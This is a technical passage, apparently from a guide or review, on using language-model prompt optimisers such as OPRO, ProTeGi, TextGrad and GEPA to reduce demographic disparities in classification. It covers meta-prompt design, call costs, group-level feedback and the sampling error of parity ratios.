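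The loop adapts OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a general way to search for solutions that a computer can score. A language model receives earlier solutions with their scores and writes new ones. A script scores these, and they go into the next meta-prompt with their scores. The paper first tests the method on fitting a straight line to data, where a solution is a slope and an intercept, and then on prompts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM 2-L answered 71.8 per cent correctly with the well-known prompt "Let's think step by step." and 80.2 per cent with the best prompt from the search, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

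The scored history seems to help the search. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions in a single batch, without feedback, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4 per cent on the training examples. Within six rounds, after a similar number of proposals, the loop found one that scored 78.2 per cent.

| | OPRO | Fairness search |
|---|---|---|
| Text that changes | The whole instruction | One sentence after a fixed task instruction |
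| Scores shown | Accuracy | Parity ratio and each group's selection rate |
| History shown | The best 20 instructions, worst first | The fairest instruction and two random ones |
| New instructions per round | 8 | 1 |
| Rounds | Up to 200 | 100 |
| Final choice | Highest training accuracy | Most accurate Pareto-optimal prompt above a parity floor |

The most important change is scoring prompts by the parity ratio instead of accuracy. Higher accuracy is always better, so the rewriting model can infer from accuracy alone which way to adjust the prompt. It cannot infer this from the parity ratio alone, so the feedback must also include each group's selection rate.

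### Two rounds by hand

In this invented history, the search has scored rounds 0 to 3 and is about to write the instruction for round 4. The last two rows show what happens next.

| Round | Fairness instruction | Women selected | Men selected | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Ignore the person's sex. | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Give women and men the positive label equally often. | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
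| 3 | Rely mainly on education and occupation. | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Do not treat marital status as evidence about income. | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 5 | If a woman's record is close to the line, choose "greater than 50K". | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The meta-prompt for round 4 contains the instruction from round 2, the fairest so far, and those from rounds 0 and 3, drawn at random. The rewriting model receives these three instructions (one of them empty), three ratios and six selection rates. Compared with no instruction, relying on education and occupation raised both groups' rates by six percentage points and left the gap at 18. Asking for equal rates narrowed the gap to 12 points. A better instruction would have to affect women and men differently. The task instruction, which the worked example reproduces, includes the hint that high earners tend to be married. If fewer of the women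 in the data are married, that hint lowers their rate. The rewriting model could therefore propose ignoring marital status. In the invented result, the women's rate is twice what it was with no instruction, while the men's is almost the same.

For round 5, the meta-prompt contains round 4 as the fairest, plus rounds 1 and 2 from the draw. Women's selection rate in round 4 is still five points below men's, and the request for something "very different" discourages another sentence about marriage. The rewriting model addresses borderline cases instead, and women now have the higher rate. The ratio is 0.83 in both rounds 4 and 5, so the rewriting model needs the selection rates to detect that the new instruction overcorrected.

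The design makes the natural next step, a milder version of the same sentence, less likely. Round 5 is now narrowly the fairest (0.833 against 0.828), so the meta-prompt will include it. Round 4, which shows the same shortfall in the opposite direction, has only a two-in-five chance of being included through the random draw. By round 50, any particular instruction other than the fairest has about a 4 per cent chance of appearing. The request for a very different sentence also discourages small corrections.

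No one has shown that rewriting models arrive at their proposals by reasoning like this. Even sound reasoning would produce only a guess, because small changes in wording can have large effects. Yang and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8 per cent on GSM8K and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5 per cent. A prompt combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored 49.4 per cent.

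### The cost in model calls

With $n$ records, $R$ rounds and $k$ new instructions per round, a search that also scores the seed prompt needs

$$n(1 + Rk) \text{ task-model calls}$$

A search with 1,000 records, 100 rounds and one new instruction per round takes 101,000 calls, including 1,000 for the seed prompt. Measuring each instruction's accuracy on 50 labelled records adds 5,050. Rewriting the instructions takes only 100 calls, so scoring accounts for nearly all of the total. A prompt for Adult is roughly 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so one search uses about 30 million input tokens.

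OPRO's default settings require even more model calls. Yang and colleagues tested eight instructions per round for 200 rounds and scored each instruction on about 261 maths problems, for a total of roughly 418,000 calls. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) needed about 21 hours to run OPRO with Google's Gemini-Pro, compared with about four hours for the plain step-by-step prompt.

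Other searches work with far fewer calls. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on seven benchmarks, including question answering and coding, and limited each search to 250 task-model calls. On average over five task models, OPRO raised the score from 59.0 to 61.5 per cent, but it returned the seed prompt unchanged in 24 per cent of runs. Their own method did best, reaching 63.5 per cent while scoring each candidate on only 10 to 30 examples.

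A search for parity can't use samples as small as those benchmarks allow. Each benchmark example gets its own score, so even 20 give some information about a prompt, but estimating a selection rate takes far more than 20 people in each group. With 1,000 records, about 331 of them women, a women's selection rate near 0.24 has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Using 250 records cuts the computation to a quarter but doubles the standard error to 4.7 points.

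Using the same records in every round probably helps, whatever the sample size. When Liu and colleagues drew a fresh sample each round, their method's average score fell by 1.4 points on the model they studied most closely.

### What to show the rewriting model

Three earlier instructions make a short history, and Cherepanova and colleagues don't compare it with a longer one. The nearest evidence is on accuracy. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, tested several kinds of history on four reasoning tasks, with three pairings of rewriting model and task model. These were the gains in accuracy over showing no history beyond the current prompt:

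| History shown | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Earlier prompts closest in meaning to the current one | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| The most recent prompts | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| The highest-scoring prompts | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| A written summary of the search so far | −0.1 to 0.3 |

The differences are small, and random draws were not among the options. Yang and colleagues found that their search did better when the meta-prompt listed instructions from worst to best, perhaps because models give more weight to what comes last. Including the scores also helped, as did adding three worked examples, though ten were no better than three. For a fairness search, these results suggest putting the fairest instruction last and always including the seed prompt, so that the rewriting model has a baseline. A longer history adds no task-model calls, so a team can try ten or twenty entries.

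It is an open question whether to show accuracy as well. The meta-prompt describes the feedback as including the accuracy of each earlier instruction, but the sample that Cherepanova and colleagues print contains only the parity ratio and the selection rates. If the search ran as printed, accuracy was not used until the final choice, and the feedback gave the LLM no reason to avoid instructions that equalised the rates by making the predictions worse.

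Accuracy would be easy to add, but an estimate from 50 labels would be mostly noise. At an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, larger than most of the differences the rewriting model would have to interpret. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to 2 points.

Methods for optimising prompts for several objectives at once offer some alternatives. *Pareto Prompt Optimization* (2025) trains a model to propose prompts using comparisons of which of two prompts dominates the other, so nobody has to set weights. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, seek efficient ways to identify either the whole Pareto-optimal set or the best prompt that satisfies a constraint. Both papers address trade-offs between objectives in general. No study has compared fairness searches with and without accuracy in the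 feedback.

### Swapping in equalized odds

Cherepanova and colleagues say that the feedback could use another fairness measure if labelled data are available, but they did not try it. For equalized odds, lines 6 to 8 of the pseudocode would compute each group's true and false positive rates and the equalized odds ratio, and the feedback would show all five numbers. The goal, the request and the rule for choosing the fairest entry would also have to change. Otherwise the meta-prompt would give equal selection rates as the goal but show scores for equalized odds.

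Sample size is the harder problem. Only about 11 per cent of the women in Adult earn more than $50,000, so 1,000 records contain about 36 such women. Changing the prediction for one of them moves the women's true positive rate by nearly three percentage points. Basing that rate on 300 women would take about 8,200 records drawn in natural proportions, which means about 820,000 model calls over 100 rounds.

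Sampling equally from each combination of group and true outcome would take fewer calls, because each of these rates is calculated within one such combination. The search data can consist of 250 high-earning women, 250 other women, 250 high-earning men and 250 other men, all chosen at random from their category. The four rates will still be unbiased, and a round will still take 1,000 calls. Selection rates and overall accuracy would be wrong on this sample unless the script reweights the four categories to their natural proportions.

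### Variety and the choice of rewriting model

If the rewriting model keeps proposing near-copies of one sentence, each one wastes a thousand calls. To counter this, Cherepanova and colleagues ask for a very different instruction and make part of the history random. They say success depends on the model's "creativity", but they don't test either method separately.

OPRO also relies on sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and on writing several instructions per round. Yang and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 1.0. At 0 and 0.5 the search often repeated the same instruction for tens of rounds, while at 1.5 and 2.0 the new instructions were less often based on earlier ones. For a fixed total of 1,600 instructions, writing eight per round did better overall than writing one, two, four or sixteen. That may not hold for a total of 100, since eight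 per round would leave only 12 rounds of feedback.

Asking for a very different sentence is probably a mistake late in a search. Tang and colleagues limited how many words the rewriting model could change and tightened the limit as the search went on. When the model wrote each prompt afresh, this improved accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points over having no limit. Starting with a tight limit and loosening it did not help. A fairness search could likewise ask for very different sentences in the first rounds and small changes to the fairest one later. In the worked example, that would allow the milder sentence called for in round 5.

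There is fairly good evidence for using a stronger model as the rewriter, though all of it comes from tasks scored on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran OPRO on GSM8K with the same model rewriting the prompts and answering the questions, and compared the resulting prompt with "Let's think step by step."

| Model | Step-by-step prompt (%) | OPRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
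| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 |

Three of the four weaker models did worse with the prompts the search produced than with the standard prompt. Each model both rewrote the prompts and responded to them, so the experiment can't separate poor rewriting from a poor response to good instructions. Llama 2 13B's final accuracy ranged from 10.4 to 31.2 per cent across four wordings of the meta-prompt, so a team using a small rewriting model should try more than one.

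Tang and colleagues tested the effect of the rewriting model by replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 while keeping the task model the same. With their own search method, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.1 points across all five task models. With OPRO, it rose for four of the five. The choice of rewriting model may matter less among newer models. When Liu and colleagues changed the rewriting model from GLM-5 to Qwen-3.5-27B, OPRO's average score rose from 67.0 to 67.8 per cent in a single set of runs.

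There is little direct evidence on fairness. Only one of the searches by Cherepanova and colleagues missed the 0.9 parity floor. It used Mistral 7B, but the same model met the floor on the other three datasets, so weak rewriting can't be the whole explanation. Using the stronger model for rewriting would add little cost, since it would make only 100 of more than 100,000 calls. It also needs no personal data, because the feedback contains only group rates and the team can invent the person in the worked example.

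### When to stop

Cherepanova and colleagues ran every search for 100 rounds and did not report how the parity ratio changed between rounds. On other tasks, most of the gain comes early. One OPRO run reached 78.2 per cent on its training examples by round 6 but did not reach 80.2 per cent until round 107. In the runs by Liu and colleagues that improved on the seed prompt, 75 per cent of the eventual gain on the search data came in the first half of the calls.

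*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found an even steeper pattern when a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote its own instructions for two text classification tasks. The first round of rewriting produced 90 to 112 per cent of the final gain, where a figure above 100 means that later rounds made performance worse. After that, only 7 per cent of rewrites on one task and 20 per cent on the other improved on the best instruction so far. Stronger models may benefit more from extra rounds. *OPT-BENCH* (2026), which had models improve machine-learning solutions over repeated attempts, reports that proprietary models gained substantially from extending the process to 20 steps, while weaker models levelled off.

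Reaching parity may take longer than improving accuracy. Much of the early gain in these studies probably comes from replacing a bare one-line prompt with one that describes the task, but the fairness search starts with a detailed task instruction. Parity also lies between two extremes, so the search can overshoot and need several corrections.

A sensible compromise is to run at most 100 rounds and stop sooner if 20 rounds in a row bring no improvement. If the last improvement came in round 10, the search would end after round 30 and make 31,000 scoring calls instead of 101,000. Improvement should be measured by the same rule used to pick the final prompt, because a search that tracks only the parity ratio could stop before it finds an instruction that is both fair and accurate.

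## Turning group errors into written criticism

The scores in the search described so far show how far an instruction fell short, but not which people the task model made wrong predictions about or what those people had in common. In other prompt optimisers, a language model reads examples of the errors and writes an explanation of what is wrong with the prompt, and a further call rewrites the prompt to fix it. Unlike a score, which can only rank existing prompts, this *written criticism* can suggest what to try next, provided it identifies the cause correctly.

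### From errors to a new prompt

The best-known early version is ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. They call the criticisms "gradients", by analogy with the numerical gradients used to train neural networks. One round works like this:

1. The task model labels 64 training examples with the current prompt, and a script collects the ones it got wrong.
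2. The script passes the errors to a rewriting model in groups of four and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have got them wrong.
3. For each reason, a second call receives the prompt, the errors and the reason, and writes an improved prompt.
4. A third call writes two paraphrases of each new prompt.
5. The script draws eight of the resulting candidates for each parent prompt, scores them, and carries the best four into the next round.

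In step 5, most of the scoring budget goes to promising candidates. The script repeatedly tests whichever candidate has the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $Q$ is the candidate's average score so far, $N$ is the number of examples it has already had, $t$ counts the steps, and $c$ sets how strongly to favour candidates with few tests. With 25 scoring calls per candidate, this rule led to a score of 0.83 on one task, against 0.77 when every candidate got an equal share.

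Pryzant and colleagues give an example from hate-speech detection. The seed prompt was "Is the following text hate speech?" The task model wrongly flagged a comment that protested at a lenient sentence and asked whether Muslim lives don't matter. According to the criticism, the prompt assumed that hate speech is always explicit, so the model could misread a sarcastic, indirect comment. The rewritten prompt defined the task as deciding whether the text targets people for their religion, gender or other characteristics, and did not mention sarcasm. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that the edit did not follow the criticism and drew instead on the model's own understanding of hate speech.

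On average across four classification tasks, ProTeGi's prompts beat the seed prompts by 15.3 per cent and those from a search that only paraphrased prompts by 3.9 per cent. The paraphrasing search tried the same number of candidates but used no criticism, so trying many wordings was enough to get most of the improvement.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the analogy to the chain rule. Training a neural network involves calculating how the error depends on the output and how the output depends on the network's weights, then combining the two. TextGrad replaces each calculation with a call to a language model. In the first call, the model receives an answer and its evaluation, and writes a criticism describing how the answer should change. In the second, it receives the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and describes how the prompt should change. A third call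 rewrites the prompt.

Suppose the task model wrongly predicts that a high-earning woman's income falls below the threshold. The first criticism might be that the answer gave too much weight to her being unmarried. The second might be that the prompt lists marriage as a sign of high income without saying how much it should count. However, the first criticism is possible only if the task model returns its reasoning as well as a label.

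In the prompt experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, GPT-4o criticised the answers of the weaker GPT-3.5, three questions at a time for 12 rounds. A script kept a new prompt only if it did better on validation questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 72.9 to 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent on an object-counting task.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the rewriting model more information. It records a *trace* of each run, which includes the model's reasoning, any tools it used and their outputs. A feedback function adds a score and an explanation, such as the error message from a program that failed to compile. The rewriting model reads these traces and the feedback for a small batch of examples, then writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the prompt it was based on for the same batch, the script scores it on a separate set of examples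 and adds it to a pool.

GEPA then picks the next parent from the candidates that are best on at least one example in that set. If prompt A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and prompt B answers 55, B can stay in the pool as long as it answers some that A gets wrong. This keeps prompts that succeed on only some questions, which a search from the best overall prompt would discard. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6 per cent on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system.

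### Why single errors are not enough

All three methods start from individual examples, but a disparity is a difference between groups' rates. The problem is clearest for demographic parity. The perfect predictor in the earlier example had a parity ratio of about 0.37, but it made no errors, so ProTeGi's first step would return an empty list and there would be nothing to criticise. When a predictor does make errors, fixing them can widen the gap because the groups' base rates differ.

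Equalized odds compares error rates between groups, so one error can't show a disparity, and a small batch contains few of the relevant errors. A batch of 64 people from Adult contains about 21 women, two of whom earn more than $50,000. If the predicting model misclassifies a quarter of such women, the rewriting model will receive about one of these errors every two batches.

Numerical gradients handle group measures without difficulty. Let $s_i$ be the probability that the model gives person $i$ the positive label, and let $\theta$ stand for the numbers in a soft prompt. If $D$ is the gap between the average probabilities in groups $a$ and $b$, then

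$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a}\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b}\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta}$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the group sizes. Each person's contribution has a sign and a weight that depend on the group, so the sum points towards a smaller or larger gap. TextGrad combines the criticisms from a batch by joining them end to end. Nothing in that operation subtracts one group's criticisms from the other's, or stops the larger group from filling most of the text.

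Criticising single examples can also produce rules that are specific to those examples. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA run on computer tasks in which the prompt grew from 5 lines to 195. The additions included "lessons" for named tasks, with exact file paths and error strings. A similarly narrow rule for Adult, such as one for self-employed women with doctorates, could correct a few predictions but leave the women's selection rate almost unchanged.

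The rules for keeping candidates have the same weakness. ProTeGi's formula treats a prompt's score as an average over examples, but a parity ratio is not an average over people, so the script would have to keep a separate tally for each group. In GEPA, every prompt that labels a person correctly ties for best on that person. A prompt that placed every woman below the income threshold would tie for best on about 89 per cent of the women in Adult. An alternative is to keep the prompts that are best for at least one group, but this would need testing.

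### Showing the rewriting model whole groups

The simplest remedy is to replace the list of errors with a *confusion table*, which counts correct and incorrect predictions, for each group. In this invented example, the task model has again labelled 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women above the line | Men above the line | Women below the line | Men below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
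| Predicted above | 10 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Predicted below | 10 | 6 | 76 | 51 |

The true positive rate is 0.50 for women and 0.85 for men. These counts show where the errors fall but not why, so the script should also break them down by other columns. Suppose 10 of the 20 high-earning women are unmarried, and the model misses 8 of them. Only 6 of the 40 high-earning men are unmarried, and it misses 4. A useful criticism might then read:

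> The model misses 10 of 20 high-earning women but only 6 of 40 high-earning men. Of the 16 people it misses, 12 are unmarried. Half of the high-earning women are unmarried, compared with 6 of the 40 high-earning men, so the hint that high earners tend to be married probably hurts women more. The prompt should tell the model not to count being unmarried against anyone whose job, education and hours point to a high income. It should not just ask for more positive predictions, because the model already wrongly predicts a high income for 9 of 60 lower-earning men.

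A script can check every count in this criticism before it is passed to the rewriting call. The claim about marriage is a hypothesis, which the next round's table will test. If the model misses just as many women under the new instruction, either the hypothesis was wrong or the instruction didn't address it. The hypothesis also rests on ten unmarried women, so another sample could easily weaken it. A search for demographic parity would need a different criticism, because it targets the gap between selection rates of 14 and 43 per cent, regardless of which predictions are correct.

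*Matched pairs* are a second kind of feedback. The script runs each record twice, changing only the protected attribute and any values that reveal it, such as "Husband" or "Wife". If the prediction changes, that pair alone shows that the attribute affected the result. Existing optimisers can therefore criticise pairs one at a time, as they do ordinary errors.

However, pairs capture only part of a disparity. Write $SR_{m \to w}$ for the selection rate that the men would have if their records said they were women. The gap then splits into two parts:

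$$SR_m - SR_w = \underbrace{(SR_m - SR_{m \to w})}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} + \underbrace{(SR_{m \to w} - SR_w)}_{\text{other differences in the records}}$$

In the table above, the men's rate is 0.43 and the women's is 0.14. If relabelling the men as women lowered their rate to 0.40, the attribute would account for 3 points of the 29-point gap, and jobs, hours, marriage and the other columns would account for the other 26. Criticism based on pairs would address only the 3 points. Measuring this split once, on the seed prompt, would help in deciding whether pairs justify doubling the number of task-model calls.

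A third approach is to show the LLM a batch of one kind of error from one group, such as harmless comments about Muslims that the model flagged as toxic. Ten such comments together may reveal a pattern that no single comment could. The risk is that the new prompt overcorrects. If the LLM sees only high-earning women whom the model predicted to be low earners, it may write an instruction that leads the model to predict high earnings for far more women and men.

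Including correct answers alongside errors might prevent this. Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, used a decision tree to find a type of question with many errors, then showed a rewriting model both wrong and correct answers to questions of that type. They tested one rewrite on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where the seed prompt scored 51.4 per cent on 500 test questions.

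| What the rewriting model saw | Accuracy (%) | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and successes of one type | 60.4 | 54 | 9 |
| Errors and successes at random | 59.0 | 52 | 14 |
| Errors of one type only | 54.6 | 35 | 19 |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error, so including successes seems to matter more than finding the right type of question. For a fairness search, the equivalent batch would contain high-earning women the model missed, high-earning women it recognised, and men with similar records. Koh and colleagues also let the script reject a new prompt if it worsens a protected measure by more than a set amount. If each group's balanced accuracy were a protected measure, this rule would block levelling down.

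Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, reached a different result about showing successes. They compared nine strategies on five datasets, using one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, both to answer questions and to rewrite prompts. Showing only failures raised accuracy by 8.0 points on average, and showing a balanced mixture of failures and successes raised it by 7.5. No strategy was best on every dataset, and they ran only one search for each combination of strategy and dataset. Both strategies lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, the closest of the five tasks to classification. A team can find out which works better for its own task by trying both kinds of batch on the search data.

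### Criticism aimed at bias

Some methods do direct this kind of feedback at bias. In *Distilling the Essence, Discarding the Dross*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose Historical Reflection-Guided Prompt Optimization (HRPO) for models that process images as well as text. HRPO keeps a history of the prompts it has tried. The model compares the successful prompts with the unsuccessful ones to write a better debiasing prompt, aiming to retain what worked and avoid repeating what failed. Hu and colleagues tested HRPO on three benchmarks with eight open and two closed models, covering ten single types of bias and two that combine attributes, and they report strong reductions in bias.

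HRPO targets stereotyped answers, which a reader can often recognise from a single example, such as a model assuming from a photograph that a woman must be the nurse. Selection rates are measured across a whole group, so HRPO's results don't show whether the same kind of reflection can equalise them. A fairness search could still easily borrow HRPO's history of contrasting prompts by showing the rewriting model the fairest and least fair instructions together, with the selection rates for each.

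FACTER, from Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2025), in *FACTER*, works on recommendations. In their illustration, a woman who liked *The Godfather* and *Pulp Fiction* gets a romantic film, while men with the same history get crime films. FACTER scores each recommendation as

$$S = d + \lambda \Delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance in meaning between the recommendation and a reference item for that user, $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the recommendation and those given to similar users from other groups, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The script sets a threshold from past data and counts any score above it as a violation. It then uses a fixed template to add a line to the prompt telling the model to avoid that pairing of user and recommendation, so no language model has to diagnose the cause.

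These are the results after three rounds on two datasets of film ratings and reviews. The counterfactual measure is the average change in the output when the protected attribute changes, and lower is better. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten recommendations, and higher is better.

| Dataset and method | Violations | Counterfactual measure | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, no fairness prompt | 112 | 0.742 | 0.458 |
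| MovieLens, FACTER | 5 | 0.591 | 0.445 |
| Amazon, no fairness prompt | 198 | 0.814 | 0.351 |
| Amazon, FACTER | 18 | 0.634 | 0.339 |

Violations fell by more than 90 per cent on both datasets, but the counterfactual measure fell by only 20 and 22 per cent. The counterfactual measure is the better guide because a recommendation can count as a violation simply for being far from the reference item, even with no difference between groups. The violation threshold also changes during the run, and Fayyazi and colleagues give three inconsistent formulas for it. After a violation, one formula lowers the threshold, one leaves it unchanged, and one raises it. Raising it would reduce the count even if the recommendations stayed the same.

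FACTER's comparison of prompt styles is more useful for a fairness search. On the Amazon data, a general warning against demographic bias left 38 violations, a list of individual bad cases left 24, and a short list of recurring patterns left 15. The three styles ranked in the same order on the counterfactual measure, at 0.721, 0.661 and 0.649. This is a small piece of evidence for describing the pattern across many errors, and it is consistent with the poor record of general "be fair" sentences in classification. FACTER doesn't measure selection rates either. It could make recommendations for similar men and women more alike while leaving a large gap between men and women as a whole.

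### How much of the gain comes from the criticism

A rewritten prompt can do better even if the criticism behind it was wrong. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators, and rewrote its own prompt over ten rounds. In some runs, the team replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones.

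Melcer and colleagues found that using wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks, though it should have made the prompt worse if criticism worked like a gradient. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles but not on the other two tasks. The researchers think the prompt rewrites mostly add general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely draw on any particular question.

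Their experiments had limited power to detect harm. With 30 runs per setting, they had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect. In the settings that used a validation set to choose among candidates, they had only five runs and a 12 per cent chance. Smaller effects could have gone undetected in both. But on the logic puzzles and the arithmetic, prompts written with feedback beat prompts that the model had "improved" without seeing any examples, though not in every setting.

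One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts shows how a false criticism can raise a score. Their puzzles allow the answer "unknown", which is occasionally correct. A model acting as critic wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite answer for all three characters. The rewritten prompt then ruled out "unknown", and accuracy rose because that answer is usually wrong. They call this "prevalence hacking". On Adult, the equivalent would be an instruction to predict that a woman's income is below the threshold whenever her record is unclear. That prediction would be correct for most women in the data, so the instruction could raise accuracy while widening the disparity.

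Reflection can also miss a simple fault. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, ran GEPA on GSM8K from a seed prompt that asked for the final answer before the working, so the working could not influence the answer. With Qwen3-4B answering and Qwen3-8B rewriting, accuracy fell from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. The rewriting model kept recommending clearer steps and more careful arithmetic, but never identified the order as a problem.

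Their own method, VISTA, reached 87.57 per cent accuracy from the same seed. One model proposes labelled hypotheses about the cause, drawing mainly on a human-written list of common faults. Another model rewrites the prompt for each hypothesis, and a script tests the results on a small batch. Without the list, accuracy was 22.97 per cent, so most of the recovery depended on people having already listed that type of fault.

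A fairness search could use a similar list of possible causes: columns that stand in for the protected attribute, stereotypes in the task instruction, a cut-off that is too strict for everyone, and labels that record past discrimination. The location of the fault in the prompt also matters. If the search can rewrite only the fairness instruction, as in the experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues, it cannot remove a misleading hint from the fixed task instruction and can at best counteract it.

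The fall to 13.50 per cent seems to need both a badly flawed seed and a rewriting model that cannot recognise the flaw, so there is good reason not to generalise from it. When GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting, the final accuracy was 23.43 per cent, almost the same as the seed's. When Liu, Xia and colleagues corrected the order by hand, GEPA raised accuracy slightly, from 85.59 to 86.53 per cent. On a set of competition maths problems, GEPA gained 5.3 and 2.0 points from two seeds and lost 0.7 from a third.

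In other studies, reflection has helped. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that, in a single search, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, another maths benchmark, from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant, while a smaller one from a handwritten prompt was not. Zhou and Cheng found that showing the rewriting model failures gave an average gain of 8.0 points, compared with 1.4 when it saw no examples. Much of that difference came from one maths dataset, without which the gains were about 1.5 points with failures shown and zero with no examples.

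The successful rewrite of the MATH-500 prompt added rules about putting the answer in a box and preferring exact values to decimals, and the successful HotpotQA edit told the model to return only the exact short answer. Rules like these can't help a fairness search much, because its task model already chooses between two fixed labels. The search has to change how the model weighs the evidence in a record. GEPA has produced prompts that go beyond answer format, such as one that told a model to search for documents linked to those it had already found. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) tested GEPA on a task closer to classification, choosing which of several solvers should handle a problem. It found that GEPA raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.4 points in three settings and lowered it by 0.4 points in a fourth.

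A team can check whether its criticisms give the rewriting model useful information about groups. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) used a related control, in which the rewriting model reflected on pseudo-errors instead of real ones. To test for fairness, the team could run a second search with the labels "women" and "men" swapped in the confusion tables, while still scoring and selecting candidates by the true rates. If the criticism matters, the swapped search should produce instructions that tend to widen the gap. If both searches find equally fair prompts, the gain probably came from trying many candidates and keeping the best.

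## Testing whether a fairness gain is real

The prompt that scores best out of many candidates may do so partly by luck. Fairness scores are especially prone to this because they often depend on predictions for a few hundred people in the smaller group.

The usual way to test a fairness gain is to score the prompt on held-out people who had no influence on it. The search breaks that condition if it puts a score computed on them into the meta-prompt, which shapes the next instruction, or if a script uses the score to pick the final prompt. These people can influence the prompt even if none of their records appear in it, because the group rates reflect the quirks of the sample.

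### Sampling error in a parity ratio

Take the rates used earlier, 0.23 for women and 0.35 for men, and suppose they come from 500 women and 500 men. The ratio is 0.66. Its sampling error is easiest to work out on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is approximately

$$SE(\ln r) = \sqrt{\frac{1-p_w}{n_w\,p_w} + \frac{1-p_m}{n_m\,p_m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.77}{115} + \frac{0.65}{175}} \approx 0.10$$

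Here $p_w$ and $p_m$ are the selection rates of women and men, and $n_w$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of women and men. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by $e^{1.96 \times 0.10} \approx 1.22$ gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 0.80. The data are therefore compatible with both a serious disparity and one that just meets the four-fifths rule.

| People in each group | 95% interval for a measured ratio of 0.66 |
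|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 to 1.24 |
| 200 | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.59 to 0.73 |

A value above 1 in this table means women have the higher rate. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many people.

The smaller group contributes most of the error. A sample of 1,000 records from Adult contains about 331 women and 669 men, which gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.82. The women's records account for nearly four-fifths of the variance, so doubling the number of men would barely narrow the interval.

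When the true ratio is close to 1, chance tends to lower the measured ratio, because the lower rate divided by the higher one can't exceed 1. If a prompt has the same underlying selection rate of 30 per cent for men and women, samples of 500 each would give an average ratio of about 0.93, and the ratio would fall below a floor of 0.9 in about 28 per cent of samples. A small sample can therefore lead a team to reject a fair prompt as well as to accept an unfair one.

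### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose a search scores 100 candidate prompts, each on its own fresh sample of 500 women and 500 men. Every candidate selects 28 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men, so every true ratio is 0.80. On average, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.98. About ten candidates will appear to meet a minimum ratio of 0.9, although none does. A team that reports the highest ratio will therefore claim near parity for a prompt that is no fairer than the others.

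Real searches score every candidate on the same people, which softens the effect. If the sample happens to contain unusually many women with managerial jobs, the women's selection rate rises under nearly every candidate, and the ranking changes little. The winner's score is inflated only by the part of the error that differs between candidates. If $\sigma$ is the standard error and $\rho$ is the correlation between two candidates' errors, the best of 100 equally good candidates will exceed the true value by about

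$$2.5\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the average winning ratio in the example falls from 0.98 to about 0.90, which is still 0.10 too high.
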